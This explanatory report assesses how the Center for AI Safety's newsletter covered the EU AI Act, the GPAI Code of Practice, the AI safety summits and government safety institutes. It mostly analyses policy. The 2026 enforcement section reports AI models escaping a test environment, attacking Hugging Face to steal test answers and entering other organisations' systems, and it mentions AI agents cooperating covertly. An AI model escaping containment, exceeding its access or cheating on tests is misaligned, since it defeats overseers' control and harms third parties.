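# The AI Safety Newsletter on the EU AI Act and international AI governance, 2023 to 2026

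## The newsletter and the events it followed

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free bulletin about artificial intelligence for readers with no technical background. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the risks of AI, helps people enter the field and campaigns for safety standards. The first issue is dated 10 April 2023 in the newsletter's forum archive (Center for AI Safety, 2023), and issue 86 followed on 24 November 2026. Between those dates, the European Union finished negotiating its AI Act, a law on AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and began to enforce it. Governments also met at four international summits on AI, and several set up public bodies to test the most advanced models.

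A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, often called a "foundation model" in reports from 2023, can do many different tasks. The models behind chatbots are examples. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate. A safety framework is a company's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its plan a Responsible Scaling Policy, and CAIS sometimes uses that name for all such plans.

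### Readers and form

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes the newsletter as a weekly for a general audience, but it was weekly only for the first few months. CAIS published 28 issues between April and December 2023, 17 in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to late November, when it was coming out every second Tuesday. News that broke just after an issue could therefore be two or three weeks old before subscribers read about it, and in 2024 sometimes older.

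In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said on its sign-up page that the newsletter had over 23,000 subscribers. A narration company, Type III Audio, also turns the issues into a podcast. CAIS reposts issues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where readers vote on posts. Among the issues there up to April 2024, the one that led with the AI Act (issue 29, January 2024) has the lowest score, 5 points. Issue 5 (May 2023), which led with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI, has the highest, 60 points. These scores are only weak evidence of what interested subscribers in general, because forum voters are a small and committed group.

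Most issues open with two or three stories of several paragraphs each, in which CAIS explains what happened, defines the terms and often adds a judgment. A list of links follows, usually with one sentence for each and no further explanation. By 2025 the list had the heading "In Other News" and separate groups for government, industry and civil society. Issues 28 and 45 are instead annual reviews of CAIS's own work, and issue 48 (February 2025) presents two CAIS papers.

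The newsletter's main stories give much more detail than the links at the end, as in Issue 26 (November 2023), *National Institutions for AI Safety*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In its story on the Bletchley summit, CAIS explained the planned panel of AI experts by comparing it with the UN's climate panel, quoted the governments' joint declaration, and objected that the declaration "doesn't set concrete policy goals". The first of the nineteen links at the end of the issue concerns the AI Act. CAIS reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models after lobbying by European AI companies, and that the entire law might be in jeopardy. It gave this dispute two sentences, which didn't explain what the law contained or which rules the three governments disliked.

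Saying that CAIS "covered" an event can mean anything from a link to a full story, and the podcast's running times give a rough measure of the difference. *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Safety Newsletter*, a listing on the outside website My Podcast Data, gives each story's start time. The story in issue 29 on the provisional deal over the AI Act runs for 4 minutes 49 seconds. An item in issue 31 (February 2024) on the Act's enforcement runs for 59 seconds, part of which is about job openings at the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises GPAI providers. The links in issue 26 take about ten seconds each.

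### The writers

Bylines apply to whole issues. They show who signed an issue, and they cannot show who wrote a given story in it.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), signed nearly all issues of its *AI Safety Newsletter*. The other names on the forum copies from spring 2023 are the user handles Oliver Z, Akash and aogara. The last is Aidan O'Gara, who signed most issues up to April 2024. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists O'Gara as an author along with Corin Katzke, Alexa Pan, Andrew Zeng and Julius Simonelli.

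The name of Katzke, an AI governance researcher, first appears on issue 16 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (July 2023). Katzke told readers in September 2025 about an upcoming move to law school and signed an issue for the last time that October. Nick Stockton's name is on issues 66 to 68, from the winter of 2025–26. Laura Hiscott's name first appears on issue 74 (June 2026). In the newsletter's archive, Hiscott signed every issue from 75 to 86, sometimes with Alice Blair.

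On European and international governance, Katzke signed these issues, always with others:

- issue 24 (October 2023), with a story on proposed international institutions for AI;
- issue 26 (November 2023), on the results of the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes;
- issue 29 (January 2024), on the provisional agreement over the AI Act;
- issue 30 (January 2024), on safety institutes in Japan and Singapore;
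- issue 34 (May 2024), on companies' promise to let the UK institute test their models before release;
- issue 36 (May 2024), on the Seoul summit;
- issue 54 (May 2025), on a meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore;
- issue 59 (July 2025), on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's duties for GPAI providers.

O'Gara and Hendrycks, rather than Katzke, signed three related issues: 21 (September 2023) and 25 (October 2023), which both looked ahead to the Bletchley summit, and 31, on the AI Office. The list of Katzke's issues is also weaker evidence of a specialism than it seems, because Katzke signed every issue from 32 to 44 and from 49 to October 2025, whatever the subject.

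### The publisher's interests

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) openly takes sides in the debates its newsletter reports. In its review of 2023 (issue 28), it wrote that reducing society-wide risks from AI "requires research and regulation", and it counts advocacy among its main lines of work. It also takes positions in news stories, writing in *AI Safety Newsletter #25* that companies' voluntary commitments were "no substitute for binding legal requirements".

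That issue also discloses that Hendrycks, CAIS's director, was attending the Bletchley summit and that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was one of CAIS's funders. CAIS also reported that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had quoted its statement on the risk of human extinction in a speech before the summit. CAIS's connections to the summit do not make its account wrong, and it was fairly unenthusiastic about the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later.

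Two weeks after that first disclosure, in issue 26, CAIS followed a favourable account of the first language model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with a note that Hendrycks was an adviser to the company. The tie bears on governance because xAI later joined the companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, at the Seoul summit. CAIS did not disclose such ties consistently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) reported on xAI's models in its links without a similar note, and readers could not tell whether Hendrycks still held the role. The same issue's story on Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI and its hiring of Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, did not mention that Wang had written a strategy paper with Hendrycks four months earlier, or that CAIS had built tests of AI models with Scale.

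CAIS had its most direct stake in California, where its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored the state bill SB 1047. CAIS disclosed this in issue 42 (October 2024), when it reported Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the bill. The bill would have required developers to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities and take steps against catastrophic risks.

Nothing in these disclosures ties CAIS to an EU institution, so the leaning to watch for in the European stories is its general one towards binding rules. CAIS has closer connections to the summits and the companies' promises, since Hendrycks attended one of the summits and advised one of the companies.

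### How often Europe and the summits made the headlines

A count of titles gives a rough idea of CAIS's priorities. An issue counts as European or international if its title or subtitle mentions the EU, an intergovernmental AI summit or a government's safety institute. It counts as US policy if its title or subtitle mentions a federal or state government or one of its bodies, an American politician or election, or a named American law or plan. An issue can count as both. The titles come from the forum copies of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* for most issues up to 44, the podcast listings for the remaining issues up to 68, and the Center for AI Safety's *Sitemap* (2026) and the newsletter's own archive after that. The count covers 84 issues. Issues 10 and 11 are missing from these lists, and issues 69 to 73 are classified by title alone. CAIS gave the number 63 to two issues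 in 2025 and skipped 64, and the count includes both issues numbered 63.

By this rule, eight issues count as European or international and 37 as US policy, including four (25, 29, 31 and 34) that count as both. A looser rule would add a few more US issues, such as issue 66 (December 2025), whose title includes "Preemption is Back", a reference to the push to stop US states from regulating AI.

| Issue | Date | In the title or subtitle | Length when narrated | Katzke signed |
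|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 5 September 2023 | UK summit | 1 min 38 s | No |
| 25 | 31 October 2023 | UK summit | 2 min 22 s | No |
| 26 | 15 November 2023 | National safety institutions, UK summit | 5 min 3 s | Yes |
| 29 | 4 January 2024 | EU AI Act | 4 min 49 s | Yes |
| 30 | 24 January 2024 | Institutes in Japan and Singapore | 1 min 38 s | Yes |
| 31 | 21 February 2024 | EU AI Office | 59 s | No |
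| 34 | 1 May 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | 2 min 14 s | Yes |
| 59 | 15 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | 4 min 19 s | Yes |

The stories under these eight headlines total about 23 minutes of audio over three and a half years. Seven appeared within eight months, from September 2023 to the start of May 2024, when the Bletchley summit and the last stage of the AI Act negotiations took place close together. The eighth followed more than a year later. None of the 27 issues since then has a headline of this kind, while at least eleven of them have US policy in the title or subtitle.

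Counting by title somewhat understates the coverage. It misses the Seoul summit, which CAIS reported in issue 36, because the headline, "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient", mentions neither Seoul nor a summit. The rule also excludes the Singapore meeting in issue 54, which was a research conference. Including both would bring the total to ten issues and 28 minutes. The count omits items in the link lists.

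It is harder to say why the headlines turned so heavily to the United States. CAIS is American, and its sister organisation was campaigning for a bill of its own in California. CAIS may also have thought that others were covering Europe well enough. One publication it recommends to its subscribers is *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, in which Risto Uuk follows the law in detail. The change of writers is a weaker explanation, because the European headlines stopped before Katzke left, and Katzke's name was on most of what CAIS published in the year between issues 34 and 59.

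### The main events in order

The dates for the Act's proposal and agreement come from the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29*. The date the Act took effect comes from *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Perkins Coie.

- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park.
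- **8 December 2023:** The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission reach a provisional agreement on the Act.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and the United Kingdom hold the second summit, in Seoul.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties still to be phased in.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the fourth, in New Delhi.

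## The EU AI Act, from negotiation to enforcement

### Before the deal

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to AIhub's *European parliament approves draft EU AI act* (2023). The vote opened talks with the member states on a final text. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI mainly by its use, so software for sorting job applications would face strict rules whatever model it ran on. Parliament added duties for the companies that make the models. In Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023), Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, called Parliament's draft the only version so far with separate requirements for those companies.

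The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote little about any of this. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #10* came out the day before the vote. The policy story, headed "Britain races ahead in governing AI", covered a letter from two US senators to Meta and the British plan for a summit, but left out the Act. Issues 5 and 6, both from May, also left it out. In October, CAIS gave the Act one sentence in issue 24, reporting that the EU was reconciling three drafts that treated open-source AI differently. The Commission, the Council (which represents the member states) and Parliament had each written a draft.

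Subscribers therefore had little preparation for the link in issue 26, in November, about opposition from France, Germany and Italy. The three governments wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties. Two European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. CAIS's warning that the whole law might be in jeopardy was reasonable because negotiators had little time before the European elections of June 2024. They reached a deal just over three weeks later that kept binding rules for the models.

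### The two tiers

Issue 29, the Center for AI Safety's *Progress on the EU AI Act*, explained the compromise. To meet basic transparency requirements, every GPAI provider would have to produce technical documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would also have to evaluate those models for systemic risks, conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), maintain strong cybersecurity, and report the models' energy consumption.

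CAIS contradicts this account in the story's opening, where it wrote that the deal contained "risk assessment and mitigation requirements for all general purpose AI systems". That wording implies that even a small company with a modest model had to assess and reduce society-wide risks. The adopted Act confirms the account in the body of the story, though the Act's details differ from CAIS's list.

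| Duty | Who bears it in issue 29 | Who bears it in the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, training-data summary, copyright policy | All GPAI providers | All GPAI providers, with less documentation for most open-source models |
| Energy consumption | Providers above the threshold | All who must keep technical documentation |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Providers above the threshold | Providers of models with systemic risk |
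| Cybersecurity | Providers above the threshold | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | All in the opening; evaluation alone in the list, above the threshold | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not mentioned | Providers of models with systemic risk |

The omission of the duty to report serious incidents matters most. Parliament had included the duty in its December announcement of the deal, so CAIS could have known of it, and it became one of the more specific parts of the Code of Practice. The energy entry is easier to excuse, because the negotiators had not yet published a legal text and the December announcement listed energy reporting among the duties for the largest models.

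### What 10^25 FLOP means

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version of Llama 3.1, its model of July 2024:

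6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative computation, so a company that uses a lot of computation in later rounds of training can exceed the threshold with a smaller model.

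CAIS wrote in January 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above the threshold. This was a fair statement, though it relied on outside estimates because neither company had published its figure. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above the threshold. The number at the end of 2026 must be higher, since developers have kept training larger models, but no official public register gives an exact total.

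Issues 29 and 59 both described the threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the definition of systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the Act, the test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. The difference will rarely matter for most large developers, but it could matter a great deal for a company that achieves frontier performance with much less computation, because under CAIS's description that company would escape the extra duties altogether.

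### Bans, exemptions and fines

Most of the Act still concerns uses of AI, which issue 29 sorted into three groups. The deal banned some uses, including social scoring, predictive policing aimed at individuals, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring, insurance pricing and the evaluation of educational outcomes, were legal but restricted. Everything else was "minimal risk" and carried no new duties. CAIS's outline is sound but a little broad, because the adopted list of high-risk uses covers pricing only for life and health insurance. The three groups also omit systems such as chatbots and image generators, whose makers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine or mark the output as artificial. CAIS mentioned those duties but put them under GPAI models.

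CAIS made an error in describing the exemptions. It wrote that the Act would not apply to "educational and research use", directly after a paragraph that listed the evaluation of educational outcomes as high-risk. The adopted Act has no exemption for education. It exempts AI that exists solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It also exempts military and national-security uses, as CAIS reported. Law enforcement is not exempt, but police may use live facial recognition in public for certain serious crimes and threats.

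CAIS correctly reported that the Act's two main ceilings on fines are 7% of annual revenue for banned uses and 3% for most other violations. Both percentages are of worldwide revenue, and the Act also sets alternative ceilings of €35 million and €15 million, respectively. For large companies, the higher of the percentage and the fixed amount applies.

CAIS ended the story with a basic error about EU procedure, saying that the European Parliament and the European Commission still had to vote on the Act. The remaining votes belonged to Parliament and the Council, while the Commission had proposed the law and had no vote on its adoption. Readers who wanted to know which governments could still block the Act would have looked to the wrong institution.

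### The AI Office and a premature announcement

Issue 29 said that national authorities would enforce most of the Act, while the AI Office could request documents from GPAI providers, evaluate their models and investigate alerts. Seven weeks later, in issue 31, the Center for AI Safety's *A New AI Policy Bill in California* blurred that division by describing the office as responsible for "requirements on high risk AI systems (including general purpose AI systems)". High-risk systems and GPAI models are separate categories in the Act, and national authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. The item also reported that the EU planned to hire 80 people for enforcement.

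The item opened with the statement that the EU "has passed its AI Act", but on 21 February 2024 the Act had not yet passed. Ambassadors from the member states had backed the text unanimously on 2 February, according to the law firm Steptoe's *AI Legal and Regulatory News Update* (2024). Parliament approved it on 13 March, the date of the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Parliament's Passage of the EU AI Act* (2024), and the Council followed on 21 May. The error did little harm, because by February few people expected the law to fail. The AI Office did exist, and five days after CAIS's item, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View February 2024* (2024) listed the Commission's decision to create it as in force.

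### The Code of Practice

The Center for AI Safety's next full story on the Act came almost seventeen months later in issue 59, *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It began with the problem the Code was meant to solve. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how. Without a code, a company could test its model and still not know whether it had done enough, and the AI Office would have had no agreed standard for judging it. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

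The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to GPAI providers in general, while Safety and Security concerns only the companies whose models pose systemic risk. Under that last chapter, each company must write a safety framework and follow it whenever it makes a major decision, such as the release of a new model. CAIS summarised the procedure in three steps:

- **Identification:** The company lists the systemic risks that its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
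- **Analysis:** The company studies each risk, for example by testing the model, and may have to bring in outside evaluators if the risk exceeds that of models already on the EU market.
- **Determination:** The company decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards before it goes ahead.

This summary is faithful, but it leaves out that the company itself sets the standard in the last step, by writing its own criteria for acceptable risk into its framework. The AI Office can then question those criteria. The Code requires each company to set limits, justify them and keep to them, but it does not set a common limit. CAIS also made outside evaluation sound more optional than it is. Companies that sign must normally arrange it, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

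CAIS wrote that companies must send first reports of serious incidents "within days". The Code sets four deadlines, depending on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Companies must also keep monitoring their models after release. They may replace a method in the Code if they can show that the alternative is at least as safe. CAIS rightly identified this provision as a way to keep the Code from becoming outdated.

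CAIS noted that although the Code is voluntary, the Act behind it is compulsory. It overstated the Code's legal effect, however, when it wrote that regulators "will assume" that a company which follows the Code also complies with the Act. Companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but under its own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence. The Act reserves a formal presumption of conformity for technical standards that European standards bodies have yet to finish. Signing still gives a company a clear list of what the AI Office will check, while a company that refuses must show by other means that it meets the same duties and can expect more questions. This strong incentive explains why CAIS, which had long argued that promises could not replace law, treated the voluntary Code so favourably.

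### Who signed

CAIS predicted that providers would "likely comply" and noted that OpenAI and Mistral had already indicated that they would. The prediction was mostly right. By the start of August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers that had fought the rules in 2023, also signed.

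Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright chapter. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign. The Act still applies to any of these companies that places its models on the EU market.

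Judged by who signed the Code, CAIS was right about most of the leading American developers, and would have been wrong about "AI providers" as a whole. But CAIS predicted compliance, which requires more than signing. The Commission could not fine GPAI providers for the first year, a delay that issue 59 did not mention. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. There is still too little public evidence to tell how well the signatories have kept to the Code.

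### Whether Europe made American laws unnecessary

Because CAIS thought the frontier companies would very likely follow the Code, it made the bolder judgment that similar legislation in the United States "may no longer be a priority for AI safety". This reasoning has some merit. A company that writes a safety framework for the AI Office will probably not write a laxer one for its American customers, and tests done before a European release also protect Americans.

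Lawmakers and campaigners did not act on that advice. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, eleven weeks after issue 59. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called it a "big comeback" for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, after the veto of SB 1047. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a month before issue 59. The Center for AI Safety's *The RAISE Act* said it would be the most significant state AI law in the country if the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

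CAIS was giving an opinion about priorities, not a forecast of what would pass, so the passage of these laws alone does not refute it. Their requirements are better evidence against it. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the Code requires only summaries, and only where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's law also protects employees who report dangers, and it requires developers to report incidents to a state agency, along with catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. An American authority that gets this information directly and can seek penalties does not have to wait for the EU to act, and it can enforce the law against a company such as Meta whether or not that company has signed the Code.

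Industry behaviour is further, though less clear, evidence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made this judgment too quickly. Transformer reported in October 2025 that technology companies fiercely opposed the RAISE Act. They would have had less reason to oppose it if the Code had already imposed all the same burdens, although some may simply have objected to the prospect of fifty different state laws. By September 2026, CAIS's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* linked to a call from OpenAI for California to strengthen SB 53 with a duty to monitor models during training and testing.

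### Delay and enforcement in 2026

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Companies therefore do not yet have to follow the rules for the high-risk examples that CAIS gave in both 2024 and 2025, such as credit scoring. In issue 59 CAIS wrote, in the present tense, that the Act "limits" such uses.

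The timetable for GPAI models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until then, the duties CAIS had described in issues 29 and 59 carried no penalties.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, published two days later, did not mention the Commission's new powers, although its lead story was about two companies that had just come under them. During internal tests, OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations. CAIS quoted an advocacy group that urged the US government to act, but did not discuss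 what European regulators could do. The next issue, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation*, linked to two pieces on the Act's rules for marking AI-generated content, one of them Anthropic's plan for labelling Claude's output. No title from then until 24 November names the Act, the delay or the Commission's new powers.

It is uncertain how far the Act covers escapes of this kind. Both companies signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the five days begin only when a company learns that its model may be involved, and OpenAI did not notice for several days that its models had escaped. The harder legal question is whether the exemption for research and testing before release covers a company's internal tests. The case for exemption looks stronger for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part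 but which OpenAI had already released.

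## Bletchley to Seoul: safety institutes and voluntary promises

### Before the summit

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) introduced subscribers to the Bletchley summit two months ahead, in a short item in *AI Safety Newsletter #21*. The British government had just published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks from the most capable models, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research on testing and standards, and a showcase of AI's benefits. CAIS reproduced the list and called the summit a "key opportunity". The objectives set no deadlines or duties, and CAIS did not suggest how readers might judge whether the summit had succeeded.

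In October, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* summarised a review of existing proposals for international bodies to govern AI. The review, by the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, sorted the proposals into seven types.

| Purpose of the body | Existing model | Difficulty that CAIS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | The UN's climate panel (IPCC) | Scientists understood climate change well before the panel existed, which is not true of AI |
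| Political consensus and norms | The UN climate convention | Broad membership makes deep agreement harder |
| Coordinating national rules | World Trade Organization | None |
| Enforcing standards or limits | International Atomic Energy Agency | AI may not be similar enough to nuclear energy |
| Emergency response | The UN's disaster-risk office | The body would have to prevent disasters, not respond to them |
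| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | None |
| Sharing benefits and access | The nuclear agency's fuel bank | Wider access spreads a risky technology |

These objections are brief and sensible, but CAIS made little use of them afterwards. When Sunak proposed an expert panel modelled on the IPCC later that month, CAIS repeated the comparison in two successive issues without mentioning the doubt it had just reported.

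The first of those issues, number 25, covered Sunak's speech before the summit. He said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that humanity might even lose control of it. He replied to sceptics that leaders should take such risks seriously even if they are unlikely, because the consequences would be so grave. Sunak also announced a British AI safety institute. The Center for AI Safety speculated that it could become a "CERN for AI" where countries would do research together under central oversight, though it said that few details were available. The institute turned out to be much more modest, a national testing body with foreign partners.

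In the same issue, CAIS described the limits of testing. Six companies had published their safety policies at Britain's request, and the G7 countries had released a voluntary code of conduct. But CAIS pointed out that a company can assess a risk and still fail to reduce it to a safe level, and that even ideal tests would not stop militaries from deliberately building dangerous systems or societies from gradually handing important decisions to machines.

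### The first institutes

Issue 26 gave CAIS's main argument for the new bodies. It starts from the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. Governments need time to learn about a new technology before they regulate it, but while they are learning, the technology spreads and becomes harder to steer. The Center for AI Safety presented the institutes as a way to shorten the learning. It described three:

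- **United Kingdom:** The AI Safety Institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million in funding. It would study misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. It could not regulate or make policy.
- **United States:** A new institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would help develop standards and provide environments for testing. It had no budget of its own yet, and NIST had only about 20 people working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. Congress later provided $10 million.
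- **Singapore:** The Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox would bring companies, academics and nonprofits together to test models. CAIS welcomed it partly because Singapore has good relations with China, and partly because its founders had written about extreme risks such as AI systems that copy themselves or deceive people.

The argument addresses only half of the dilemma, because learning faster helps only if somebody can act on the knowledge in time, and none of these bodies could block a release. They also couldn't compel a company to hand over a model, so even the learning depended on the companies' consent. The White House had gone a little further that autumn with an executive order requiring developers of the largest new models to share their own safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

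The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was also loose about what counted as an institute. The subtitle of its *AISN #30*, from January 2024, listed "Japan and Singapore's National AI Safety Institutes". Japan had announced an institute, which had not yet opened, along with 192 pages of draft guidelines for companies. The Singapore item was about a draft governance framework for generative AI, which was open for public comment. Japan's institute opened the next month, and Singapore designated one of its research centres as its safety institute in May.

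### The Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU, acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. CAIS's complaint that the document lacked concrete policy goals was fair. The blog post *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* singles out one passage as the main point. The signatories affirm there that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourage them to be open about their plans, but they set no limit on what a developer may build.

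A more demanding text would probably have had fewer signatures. On the second day of the summit, only ten countries and the EU joined a statement on testing. Rappler reported that China was absent that day and did not join. CAIS had described this trade-off between breadth and depth a month earlier, but it did not apply it to Bletchley or mention China's absence from the testing statement.

### The promise to test models before release

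In two sentences on the testing statement, CAIS reported that eight leading AI companies had agreed to give several governments early access to their models, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those that would share them for private testing before release.

Many others read the announcement the same way. Axios ran the headline *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), and the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that the companies had agreed to arrangements for government tests. They had good reason to think so, because Sunak (2023), closing the summit in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release. He then welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access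 that the UK has to their models".

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement from the session, is much weaker. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, before and after release, for models "developed within their countries". The statement does not commit any company to give the British institute a model. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic praising the institute, but neither promises it a model.

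Six months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in *AI Safety Newsletter #34* (1 May 2024) that the promise had failed. Citing Politico, it said that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which CAIS called the most powerful model available to the public, without such a test. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Others at the companies worried about delays and leaks of trade secrets. CAIS called the episode "a strong signal" that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

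On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter doubted that the commitment had ever existed and suspected that Politico had garbled something. One of the issue's authors looked into it and conceded, in a reply under the Center for AI Safety's copy there, that nobody had published the details of an agreement, but thought the companies had probably made a verbal one and broken its spirit. The commenter answered that the supposed agreement might be only the statement from the testing session. Another reader found it odd that no company had said so when Politico asked. The author allowed that the commenter could be right, in which case the companies had not broken a commitment, and rewrote the first paragraph.

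The original is still available in the podcast description by the Center for AI Safety (2024) and in full on the discussion site LessWrong, as *AISN #34*.

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the promise | CAIS itself | Sunak, whose announcement CAIS quotes |
| What the companies promised | To share models with the UK institute for testing before release | To "work together" with governments on testing before release |
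| What Politico's reporting does | "shows" that the commitments fell through | "suggests" that they fell through |
| Headline | Companies "Fail to Uphold Safety Commitments" to the institute | The same |
| Conclusion | Companies should not be trusted where safety conflicts with business | The same |

The new opening is accurate, but the rest of the story still depends on the old one. A company that only agreed to work with governments in general can hardly have broken a commitment to the institute. The version on CAIS's website has no note about the change, and people who had read the issue by email or on LessWrong would not have seen the correction.

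The evidence supports a narrower charge, which differs by company, and the case against Meta is weak. Politico quoted Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute and that companies could not satisfy every country separately. CAIS turned this into a claim that Meta need only obey American regulations. Clegg's position fits the Bletchley statement, which links each government's role to models developed in its own country.

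An earlier announcement, which neither CAIS nor the commenter mentioned, puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a more awkward position. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), given that June, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models" for safety research. This is Sunak's account of their promise, and "early or priority" need not mean before release. But the companies did not dispute it, and they gained some goodwill from it.

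The "strong signal" CAIS saw also had a more ordinary explanation. The institute was six months old and still building its tests. Clark had told Politico that Anthropic was working with it on how government testing might operate, but CAIS left that out. In June 2024, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year. By August 2026, both the British and American governments were getting early access to frontier models, according to the law firm TLT (2026).

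### The case against relying on promises

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, three weeks after issue 34. The Center for AI Safety argued in *AI Safety Newsletter #36* that such promises are not enough.

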